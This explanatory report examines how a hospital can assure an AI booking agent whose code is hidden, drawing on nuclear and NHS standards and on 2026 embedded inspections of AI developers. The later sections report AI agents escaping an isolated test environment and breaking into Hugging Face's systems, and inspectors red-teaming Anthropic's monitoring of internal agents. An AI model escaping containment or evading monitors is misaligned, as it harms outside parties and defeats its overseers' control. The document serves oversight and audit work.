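A weakness of the nightly hash is that the supplier's own software reports it. Hardware attestation moves that job to the processor. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, where the company that operates the computer cannot read it. When a program starts in a protected area of the machine, often called a secure enclave, the processor hashes it. The hospital then sends a fresh random number, and the processor uses a key that traces back to the manufacturer to sign the hash and the number together. The random number lets the hospital tell a new signature from a replayed one. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the one on the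 sealed list, a genuine processor has loaded the listed program.

The signature covers only what the processor hashed. Many AI services load their prompts and routing rules from a database after the program starts, and an engineer could change those without affecting the signature, unless the attested program hashes them too. The hospital must also confirm that its requests reach the attested machine and not another one. Engineers do this by having the program create the connection's encryption key inside the protected area and include it in the signed statement. Even then, the hospital is trusting the chip's manufacturer and assuming that nobody with physical access has broken the protection.

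An enclave can also run a confidential test. The supplier loads its encrypted model, the hospital loads its encrypted test letters, and only the score comes out, so the supplier doesn't see the letters and the hospital doesn't get the model. A signed statement can then link the score to the hashes of the model and the test program, so the hospital can later check that the live service uses the model that earned the score. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time.

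### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof can provide similar evidence without relying on special hardware. The supplier first commits to its weights by publishing a string that fixes them without revealing them, much like the hash of the sealed list. It then runs the model on an input and translates the whole calculation into a very large set of equations, with the weights as hidden values. Finally, it produces a proof that it knows values that satisfy all the equations and match the published string. Anyone can check this proof without learning anything else about the weights. A supplier without such values would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

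The supplier might prove that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular letter, or that it scored 99% on a test set. The hospital could then be sure that the supplier hadn't invented the score or used a better model for the test. But if the test set contains no letters from 29 February, the proof doesn't show how the model handles them. The proof also covers only the committed model, which may not be the one that serves the hospital. To show that the committed model is the one in use, the supplier would have to attach a proof to each live answer.

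Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to account for every step of the calculation. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters performs about a trillion multiplications for each token it writes. So for now, such proofs seem better suited to a small model, or to a single important claim about a larger one, than to every booking at a hospital.

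### Checking the claim that every site is the same

The third claim in the booking agent's safety case is that every site runs the version and configuration that the supplier tested. The officer cares most about their own hospital, and a signed hash from the live service would largely settle whether the claim holds there. Other hospitals matter because the supplier cites their experience as evidence, and a year without incidents at those hospitals is weak evidence if they run a different version or configuration.

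If someone has to check each site by hand, the arithmetic is the same as for counting clean tests. If 5% of sites run a different configuration, the chance that 59 random checks all miss them is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. So if 59 random sites all match, the officer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of sites differ. If the supplier has only 200 sites, 51 checks are enough, because nobody needs to check the same site twice.

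The officer or an independent inspector has to choose the sites at random. If the supplier chooses them, 59 matches show only that it could find 59 good sites.

Even an honestly chosen sample can't establish that every site runs the tested system. If one of 200 sites differs, 59 random checks will miss it about 70% of the time. Someone has to check every site, which is impractical by hand but easy if each site automatically reports a signed hash. Without such reports, the officer should ask the supplier to claim only that fewer than 5% of sites differ.

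The figure of 59 also depends on every check detecting any difference. If the inspector uses a statistical comparison that catches only 77.4% of altered systems, each check finds a problem with probability 0.05 × 0.774, or about 3.9%, and the number of sites rises to 76. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about four of the 76 would fail even if every site were running the correct system, so the inspector would need a more reliable way to examine the sites that fail.

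These checks only show whether a site matches at the time of the check, and its settings may change later. The arithmetic for sampling days is the same as for sampling sites. If a clinic's settings are wrong on 5% of days, checks on 59 random days will miss the problem less than 5% of the time. A nightly report is better, though an engineer could still change a setting in the morning and restore it before the report. The supplier should therefore also log each change, with the time and the name of the person who made it.

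Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major changes as they happen, and leave fast-moving matters such as configuration drift to continuous automated monitoring. They also want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

### Changes that should reopen the safety case

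If the safety case records in advance which claims depend on which parts of the system, the officer can reopen only the claims affected by a change. Reopening the whole case after every change would be less practical, because the officer would never finish reviewing it.

| Change | Claims to reopen | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new, retrained or compressed model | Error rate; rare inputs | Repeat the tests on the new model |
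| A change to a prompt, filter or routing rule | Error rate; rare inputs | Repeat the stated list of odd inputs, then sample live bookings |
| A new tool or a wider permission | Appointments table only; error rate | Check what the agent's account can now change |
| An update to the hospital's records software or the agent's fields | Schema mapping; error rate | Send every permitted value of each affected field |
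| Use in a new clinic or for a new group of patients | Error rate | Draw new test letters from that clinic |
| A serious incident, or one that is missing from the log | Complete log; any claim that the incident contradicts | Find out who knew and when |
| A hash that doesn't match, or a report that doesn't arrive | Same version everywhere | Ask for the change log, and treat the site as untested until the supplier explains |

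The hospital causes several of these changes itself, as it did when its records update sent weights to the dose checker in pounds. The officer therefore needs reports from the hospital's IT department as well as from the supplier.

Urgent security repairs are harder to fit into this scheme. A full test of the error rate occupies a clerk for 12 weeks, and a supplier that finds a security hole in its agent can't leave it open for that long. The hospital could agree in advance to let the supplier install such a repair at once, if it reports the new hash the same day and keeps the old version ready in case the new one fails. The clerk would then check a random sample of 299 live bookings. If all of them are correct, the officer can rule out an error rate of 1% within days, which is a much weaker result than 1 in 10,000 but enough to catch a repair that has gone badly wrong.

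## Substitute evidence for software that cannot be read

Engineers were approving software they couldn't read long before anyone sold language models. A power station that needs a new pressure sensor may have to buy one with a small computer inside. Sensors without software may no longer be on sale, and a custom-built one may cost too much, according to Energiforsk's *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (2022). The maker usually treats the code as a trade secret, but the operator still has to show that the sensor is safe.

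### Software of uncertain pedigree

Software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) is ready-made software, such as an operating system, a code library or a complete industrial controller, that comes with little record of its design. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises their 2001 study of it for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. They accept that such software can be very reliable, because many users report faults and the maker corrects them. However, the buyer has to show that it is reliable for one particular use. Ready-made software also tends to include functions that the buyer doesn't need and that could interfere with safety.

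One recommended approach is to build the safety case in five stages. The first stage sets out the claims, before anyone chooses a product, so that the claims reflect the dangers of the job.

| Stage | What the buyer establishes | With the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | What safety requires, whatever the technology | An urgent referral must stay urgent |
| Architectural | What each part could do wrong, what would limit the damage, and what evidence each part needs | The database limits where the agent can write |
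| Implementation | Whether the planned tests and analyses gave the expected results | Results of the test writes and the odd inputs |
| Installation | Whether the set-up matches the design, and whether staff can report faults and work around them | Clerks know how to report a wrong booking and how to book by hand |
| Operational | Whether the system is safe in use and stays so after changes | Samples of live bookings, and incidents at other hospitals |

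At the architectural stage, the buyer compiles an "evidence profile" for each bought-in part. It can include test results, analyses of the product and of how the maker built it, records of earlier use, and certificates from third parties. Bishop and colleagues think that tests and records of use, which don't require access to the code, are often enough. For the most demanding uses, analysing the source code may be essential.

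The worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on explosive dusts. It had to give fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000 consultations. It ran on Microsoft Windows, and the DUST-EXPERT developers did not examine the Windows code. Instead, their safety case listed how each bought-in part could fail dangerously and what would reveal the failure. For instance, if the programming system turned a correct rule into faulty code, a separate analysis or one of two kinds of test should reveal the error. If Windows failed, the user would notice a crash or a freeze.

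The defence against Windows faults looks like the weakest on the list, since an operating system might also corrupt a number without crashing. The developers partly addressed this risk by having the program display the values it had received for the user to check.

### The nuclear regulator's two-part test

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates British nuclear sites. Under its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an operator may normally claim only that a computer-based system fails in no more than about three of every ten demands. To claim anything better, the operator needs a two-part justification.

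One part is production excellence, meaning evidence that the maker built the system well. The operator shows that the maker worked from a complete and unambiguous specification, followed recognised standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not design the system must do some of the testing.

The other part is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, where practicable with methods the supplier did not use. The team may analyse the source code, run its own tests and check the supplier's test programme for gaps.

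Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. A careful process makes faults less likely, but most of the evidence for it comes from the people who followed it. An outside search is more independent but can't find every fault. ONR may therefore ask for less of one part if the other is strong, but both have to be sound.

If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to look back through the production process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks, rather than let the supplier simply correct the faults found. A hospital could adopt this rule at no cost. If the clinical safety officer's first hundred odd letters turn up six faults in the booking agent, the officer has learned something about the supplier's testing that still holds after those six are corrected.

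ONR applies the same test to "smart" devices, such as sensors and valve controllers with a built-in processor. Most of the evidence about how these devices are produced belongs to the maker, so operators often sign a non-disclosure agreement. *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) says that ONR expects the operator's assessors to see the maker's evidence even though it is commercially sensitive.

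The assessors will usually find gaps. They can sometimes cover a small gap with other evidence. For example, if the maker has no formal training programme, the engineers' CVs may show that they were competent. A larger gap needs extra work aimed at it, and the maker may have to do that work.

If the maker refuses to release the code, the operator must show that it made reasonable efforts to get it. What happens next depends on how much the plant relies on the device:

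| Safety class | Lowest failure rate the operator may claim | If the maker withholds the code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (least important) | 1 in 10 demands, or 1 in 100 with stronger evidence | ONR may accept a wider range of other checks, such as extra testing |
| 2 | 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 with stronger evidence | Statistical testing may be appropriate, with a justification of why nothing better was practicable |
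| 1 (most important) | Better than 1 in 1,000 | ONR expects rigorous analysis of the code, and its guidance on smart devices describes no substitute |

A certificate can help with a class 3 device, at the bottom of this scale. The operator may be able to use a report from an accredited test house after checking which standard the testers applied, what limits they set and whether the report fits the intended use. Regulators don't have to accept such a certificate. The 61508 Association's *CASS Guide 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), which sets out one scheme for assessing software, warns that the Health and Safety Executive's inspectors are not committed to accepting the scheme's assessments as sufficient evidence of safety.

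The booking agent's claimed error rate, 1 in 10,000 writes, is at the British nuclear limit for a single computer-based system. If statistical testing is part of the case, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects 99% confidence, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, or 19 weeks of a booking clerk's time. By nuclear standards, a supplier that withholds its code could claim about 1 in 1,000 at best. The hospital may reasonably accept less evidence, because a wrong booking does less harm than a reactor accident. Still, the supplier seems to be asking for a top-class rating on the kind of evidence that ONR accepts for minor devices.

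### Proven in use, and Ariane 5

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. Under it, assessors can judge how a maker developed a product, and they can also accept a "proven in use" argument, which relies on a long record of operation without dangerous failures.

The record has to be very long. At the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels, the best failure rate is one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation. By the same arithmetic as for clean tests, 95% confidence in that rate requires about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one device or about four months for 1,000 devices. Each level requires ten times as many hours as the one below it, so the highest requires about 3 billion.

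These hours count only if someone would have noticed and recorded a dangerous failure, and if the operating conditions were close enough to those of the new use. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, shows why similar conditions matter. Its guidance software came from the smaller Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never exceeded that limit while the routine was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds into the flight. The backup guidance unit shut down first, then the main unit, which ran the same software. The rocket broke up seconds later.

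More Ariane 4 flights would have added hours to the record without revealing the fault. Someone could have found it by comparing the two rockets' speeds with the limit in the code. A buyer who can't see the code can't check the limit, but can still ask what range of values the software has handled elsewhere and check whether their own values fall outside it. If no other hospital's records use a code for "allergies not yet asked", the agent's past performance at those hospitals gives the officer no evidence of how it will handle that code.

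Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, list the same weakness among the limits of field experience. They also note that field experience may not have exposed every relevant error. Suppose the agent's supplier cites two million bookings at 40 hospitals with no serious complaint. Two million error-free bookings would be far more than the claim needs, but nobody checked these one by one. If the agent changed an urgent referral to routine, the patient may have waited longer without knowing why.

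Updates cause a further problem. Bishop and colleagues use a theory of reliability growth to work out the worst case. If a product starts with N faults, users have run it for a total time t, and each fault causes d failures before someone fixes it, then

average time between failures ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the agent had 20 faults at release, each causes two failures before the supplier corrects it, and 200 hospitals have used it for five years. That makes 1,000 hospital-years, so the average hospital should go at least 68 years between failures. With 200 hospitals, there would be one somewhere about every four months.

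Now the supplier adds functions that contain five new faults. After two weeks, users have only about eight hospital-years of experience with the new functions. The guaranteed average time between failures falls to about two years at each hospital, or about four days across all the hospitals. If the supplier adds as many new faults every fortnight, the average never recovers. In the theory, updates that only correct faults don't lower it, so it would help the officer to know which updates add functions.

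### What a hospital can ask for in England

The NHS in England divides the safety work between manufacturer and hospital. Under the standard DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system identifies the risks to patients, reduces them to an acceptable level and writes a Clinical Safety Case Report. Under DCB0160, the hospital assesses the system in its own setting. Each appoints a clinical safety officer.

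The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, a weaker duty than compliance. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply and for extending it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions. NHS England staff nevertheless call the present standards mandatory, and hospitals routinely check for DCB0129 when they buy. A public consultation on revising both standards ran until 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

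A hospital has the right to ask for the Clinical Safety Case Report, according to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026). The report should list the risks, the controls built into the system, and any controls that the supplier leaves to the hospital. This right matters particularly for software that is also a medical device, because the manufacturer's risk file under ISO 14971, the international standard for such devices, is private, and the hospital is entitled only to a statement of the remaining risks. DCB0129 also applies when the software is part of a health IT system. Shahidipour's example is a drug-interaction checker within an electronic prescribing system, so DCB0129 would probably cover the dose checker too.

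Some suppliers send the report with every update, but with others hospitals have to ask for it. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) describes the effort hospitals can need to find out that a new release is coming, before they can ask for its documents. The right to the report also doesn't give the officer access to the agent's prompts, schema mapping or release records. The hospital should write that access into the contract before it pays, while the supplier still wants the sale.

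However good the supplier's report is, the hospital has to establish several things itself:

- how its own clerks and clinics will use the agent, and what could go wrong there;
- whether the agent works safely with its records system;
- whether staff have the training that the report assumes;
- whether every control that the supplier left to the hospital is in place.

The last item is easy to miss. For example, the supplier's report may require a clerk to approve every cancellation, while the hospital assumes the agent asks for this approval automatically. Both safety cases can then look complete even though nobody is approving cancellations.

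The buyer also has to give the supplier information. Hawkins and Kelly, writing about defence projects, found that some suppliers claimed to have developed safe software without understanding how it could contribute to an accident in the finished vehicle or weapon. They want the buyer to tell each supplier early which hazards its software could contribute to, and how seriously. The agent's supplier can't know that this hospital closes a referral when someone cancels its only appointment, so the officer should tell the supplier.

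NHS England's focus groups identified AI as a major gap in both standards. In the consultation, NHS England also asked whether old systems that never met the standards might qualify through a retrospective "proven in-use" justification. A system that has run in the same hospital for 15 years partly avoids the Ariane problem, where software that worked in one setting fails in another, but it would still need reliable records of what went wrong.

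### Moving a claim onto the hospital's own database

A buyer can also redesign the system around the hidden software so that safety depends less on it. Bishop and colleagues list several ways to do this, including isolating the software from critical functions, putting it inside a "wrapper" that allows only some of its features, checking its results for plausibility, and adding an outside interlock that limits the damage.

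The fourth claim in the booking agent's safety case, that the agent cannot write outside the appointments table, suits this treatment, because the hospital can make its database refuse such writes. The officer then has to check the permissions instead of the agent:

1. The database administrator creates an account for the agent alone. It may read the tables the agent needs and may add, change or delete rows only in the appointments table.
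2. On a copy of the database, the administrator logs in with that account and tries to add, change and delete a row in every other table. If there are 400 tables, that makes 1,197 attempts, which a script can finish in minutes. All of them must fail.
3. The administrator then makes a permitted change to an appointment, which must succeed. Otherwise a mistyped password would also have made all 1,197 attempts fail, and the test would have proved nothing.
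4. The administrator checks that the account can't widen its own permissions, and that it can't call any stored procedure (a small program kept in the database) that has wider permissions than the account.
5. The administrator lists every other account the supplier holds, including the one its engineers use for repairs, and removes or restricts it.

This test does not involve the agent. The database treats every request from the account alike, so testers don't have to predict what letters the agent might receive or whether it would recognise a test. The attempts also cover every table and every kind of change, which is impossible with letters.

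The test does reveal a flaw in the claim's wording. When the agent cancels a patient's only appointment, the hospital's own software closes the referral, which is in a different table. The agent caused that change even though its account never touched the table. The administrator should therefore list the automatic rules that act on changes to appointments. The officer can then ask for a more exact claim, that the agent's account can change only the appointments table and that its changes can affect other tables only through the listed rules.

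The claim now depends on the database software, whose code the hospital probably can't read either. Bishop and colleagues mention database engines as an example of SOUP. But refusing a write is a narrow function that a great many organisations use every day under similar conditions, so it is a good candidate for a proven-in-use argument. A mistaken change to the permissions is more likely to cause trouble, so the administrator should rerun the script every night and after each database update.

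Permissions can't stop a wrong booking inside the appointments table, but the hospital can write its own simple rules to catch some of those errors. If the referral record is marked "urgent" and the new booking isn't, a rule can hold the booking for a clerk. This would catch the fault with letters dated 29 February even if nobody knew about it. It works only if the hospital records urgency in a separate field, because a simple rule can't reliably find it in the text of a letter. A similar rule for the dose checker could query any weight that is implausible for the child's age, such as 44 kilograms for a five-year-old.

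The officer should not claim too much for these rules. ONR warns inspectors about operators who claim a large risk reduction by combining several modest computer-based protections, since a shared fault could defeat them all. For example, if the agent and the hospital's rule both read urgency from the same wrong field, the rule will not catch the agent's mistake. ONR lets operators claim a combined risk reduction of no more than about a factor of ten for such low-grade systems, unless they justify them as full safety systems.

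### What carries over to AI models

The defences around the software carry over best, because they don't depend on how the software works. A database rejects a forbidden write whether it comes from a language model or a conventional program. The officer can also follow Bishop and colleagues' advice to introduce bought-in software where a failure would matter least. The agent could begin with routine physiotherapy appointments and move to cancer referrals only after the hospital has its own record of the agent's performance.

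Evidence of good production is weaker for an AI model. ONR's test relies on a specification and on checks that each stage of development met the requirements set by the stage before. Hawkins and Kelly also want suppliers to trace every safety requirement through the design to the finished code. An AI supplier can write down that the agent must preserve urgent flags, train the model with that aim and test the result, but it can't point to the weights that carry out the requirement. Its records may still show that it chose the training data carefully and investigated every failed test, but they can't establish that the model does what the supplier intended, so the safety case has to rely more on independent checks.

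Those checks are also harder to apply to an AI agent. ONR wants statistical tests to match real use and to start from the same state every time. This is much easier to arrange for a pressure sensor, whose input is a single number, than for an agent that reads letters and keeps notes. Static analysis examines source code without running it, and it has no equivalent that could establish how a large set of weights will respond to every letter.

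The nuclear industry is only a limited precedent for approving AI products whose code the maker withholds. ONR says that its approach to smart devices takes advantage of their relatively simple functions, and it defines them as devices whose users can't add or change functions. A language model has very broad functions, and anyone who edits its system prompt can give it new ones. ONR also makes the most allowance for withheld code when the plant relies little on the device.

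The record of earlier use is also likely to be short. When a supplier replaces or retrains the model, both the record and the count of clean tests have to start again, because the officer can't estimate how many new faults the change introduces. The hospital could also negotiate a fixed version with four planned updates a year and exceptions for urgent security repairs. It would then have about three months to build up a record for each version, though that may still be too little for the claim.

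Much of the booking agent is ordinary software, though, so the officer can still insist on reading parts of it, such as the schema mapping. If the supplier calls the mapping confidential, the hospital can offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement, as nuclear operators do for a sensor's design records.

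## Relying on inspectors who were allowed inside

A supplier that won't show its schema mapping to the hospital, even under a non-disclosure agreement, may agree to show it to an inspector. The inspector examines the internals and writes a report, and the clinical safety officer signs based on the report. British phone companies relied on this kind of inspection when the analysts in Banbury read Huawei's source code.

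The officer then has to judge the report instead of the mapping. An accurate report may cover much less than its title suggests, and it may repeat supplier claims that nobody checked.

### Reading an inspector's report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. It said it had not assessed the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A hospital that cited this assessment as evidence that the model behaves as intended would be using it to support a claim METR did not examine. The officer should therefore read an assessment's scope before its findings.

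The officer also needs to know which statements the inspector checked. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it two versions of the model to test, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could test the models itself. Unless it confirmed the questionnaire answers some other way, they are written representations, which are formal statements by the supplier that the reviewer hasn't checked. Auditors of company accounts also collect written representations, but international auditing standards don't allow a conclusion based on these alone.

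Someone other than the inspector may also have had control over the text. METR said at the start of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, METR approved the final wording, and neither paid the other. Readers who know these terms can take them into account. If a report doesn't state its terms, the officer can't tell whether the supplier removed a finding.

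An inspector who asks for a record and doesn't get it should report the refusal and the reason given. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an inspector who reports "we found no missing incidents" ever saw the support tickets.

### Inspections at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In March 2026 METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours.

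The next inspection followed an accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. They were due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI later agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

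The three inspectors had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading the entries at ten seconds each would take one person about 3,300 hours, and three people working eight-hour days have 144 hours in six days. So they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the inspectors, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. This makes the findings less certain, but readers can take that into account because the inspectors explained how they had worked.

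METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers had "a deep level of access" to OpenAI's internal infrastructure, including code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the inspectors weren't free to disclose where it had done so.

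OpenAI told the two outsiders that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot. A reviewer who cites the October summary can therefore say that two outsiders found faults in the July system, but has only OpenAI's written statement that the present system is free of them.

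OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire cover the first phase of a larger programme, and thezvi quotes their terms at length. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

| Inspection | People and time | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents | Findings within a longer METR report, with some context removed and not every removal marked |
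| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | Transcripts and messages; no queries to the model involved | A detailed report; OpenAI could redact almost anything not already public |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions that the inspectors could not disclose |
| Accenture at Anthropic | A team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Reporting standards not yet settled |
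| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with any effect of redactions explained |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Limited to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model, and training, test and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
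| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, selected models, safety case documents | Findings, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team that studies the inner workings of models | Model internals during training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

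The two summer inspections at OpenAI suggest a trade-off between how much inspectors see and how much they publish. The inspectors saw a great deal in the pilot but published little, whereas after the Hugging Face incident they had less access and published a detailed report. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but an officer who reads only public documents should expect to learn the least from the inspections with the most access.

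The officer should also ask who an inspection is for. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, because OpenAI's researchers will use it to correct faults during training. In thezvi's view it looks a lot like contract work, and an outside reviewer can't take much assurance from it.

### The terms that Apollo Research accepted

The terms on which Apollo Research is checking its four claims about subversion explicitly address problems that most inspectors will face.

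OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For instance, if OpenAI removed every example of a fault, Apollo could still report that the fault exists and that the examples are missing. Readers would then know that they were relying on Apollo's word for the fault.

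Apollo must also say which questions it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. This is probably the most useful term for an outside reviewer, because without it, a report that found no problems with three claims and never examined the fourth could easily be mistaken for a report that had checked all four and found no problems.

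The terms for conversations with employees are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish anything based on one unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an inspector works at the booking agent's supplier under the same rule, and a support engineer mentions that the team closes some complaints without logging them. The inspector could look for such complaints in the ticket system and publish the findings. Failing that, the inspector could ask the supplier for a written representation confirming the engineer's account. This would be strong evidence, because a supplier that confirms something so damaging is probably telling the truth. If the engineer had instead said that the team logs everything, the supplier would readily confirm it, and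 the confirmation would add very little. The officer should therefore check whether each attestation helps or hurts the supplier, as well as whether it exists.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly is therefore unlikely to approach Apollo.

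Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said in December that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The four-month pilot was agreed in mid-November and can't finish before mid-March, so nobody yet knows whether they are right. If Apollo can't reach a definitive finding, its terms allow it to say so.

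### The dispute over employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just committed his company to giving outsiders desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's November agreements provide much less than Altman promised.

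Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes her as saying that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the inspecting team. For anyone reviewing a safety case, the most important criticism may be thezvi's, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

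Some of the critics knew the arrangements from inside. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him and two other safety researchers. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to quietly walk back. OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. They may have a grievance, but thezvi points out that the firings could discourage other employees from speaking freely to inspectors.

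OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

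Few outsiders have ever seen a developer's unreleased models and training data, so these assessors have deep access by past standards. But they can't ask staff unplanned questions, as an employee could. How much that matters depends on the claim being checked. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and may not need many interviews to find bad behaviour in the records. An inspector checking whether staff skip safety reviews when they're in a hurry would need the interviews and the Slack messages.

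Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the November agreements, argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development, and that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's own pilot gives it less access than that.

Suppliers have reasons to resist full access besides protecting the trade secrets in particular files. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who works in the building overhears conversations and learns how engineers solve problems, which redacting documents can't prevent. An inspector's papers may also end up in court. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While inspections remain voluntary, a company that invites inspectors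 also takes legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid.

Other industries have found ways to reduce these risks. Inspectors can work on the company's own devices, and US law bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from taking a job with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules of this kind, inspectors could in some respects be a smaller risk than ordinary employees, who may be free to join a competitor. They think developers largely have to accept the remaining reputational risk, since an inspection that could never embarrass the company would provide no assurance.

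They recommend that inspectors get the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer should grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the inspectors. At a minimum, the inspections should cover how the developer monitors and restricts its internal AI agents and whether its models are aligned. A senior employee should be responsible for responding to the findings, and serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body.

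They also want inspectors present continuously, since findings go out of date as the developer changes its systems. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too close to the people they inspect, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that inspectors publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, but the inspectors would control the text and state whether any redaction was material to a conclusion. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts. Apollo's redaction terms are close to these, but its pilot is temporary and its access to staff is much narrower.

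An agreement can also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication after seeing the findings. This may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also tend to leave only favourable reports in public. An officer who finds five good reports on a supplier should therefore ask how many inspections took place.

### Who pays the inspector

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting aren't settled, and is discussing pilots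 with non-profits that would use their own money.

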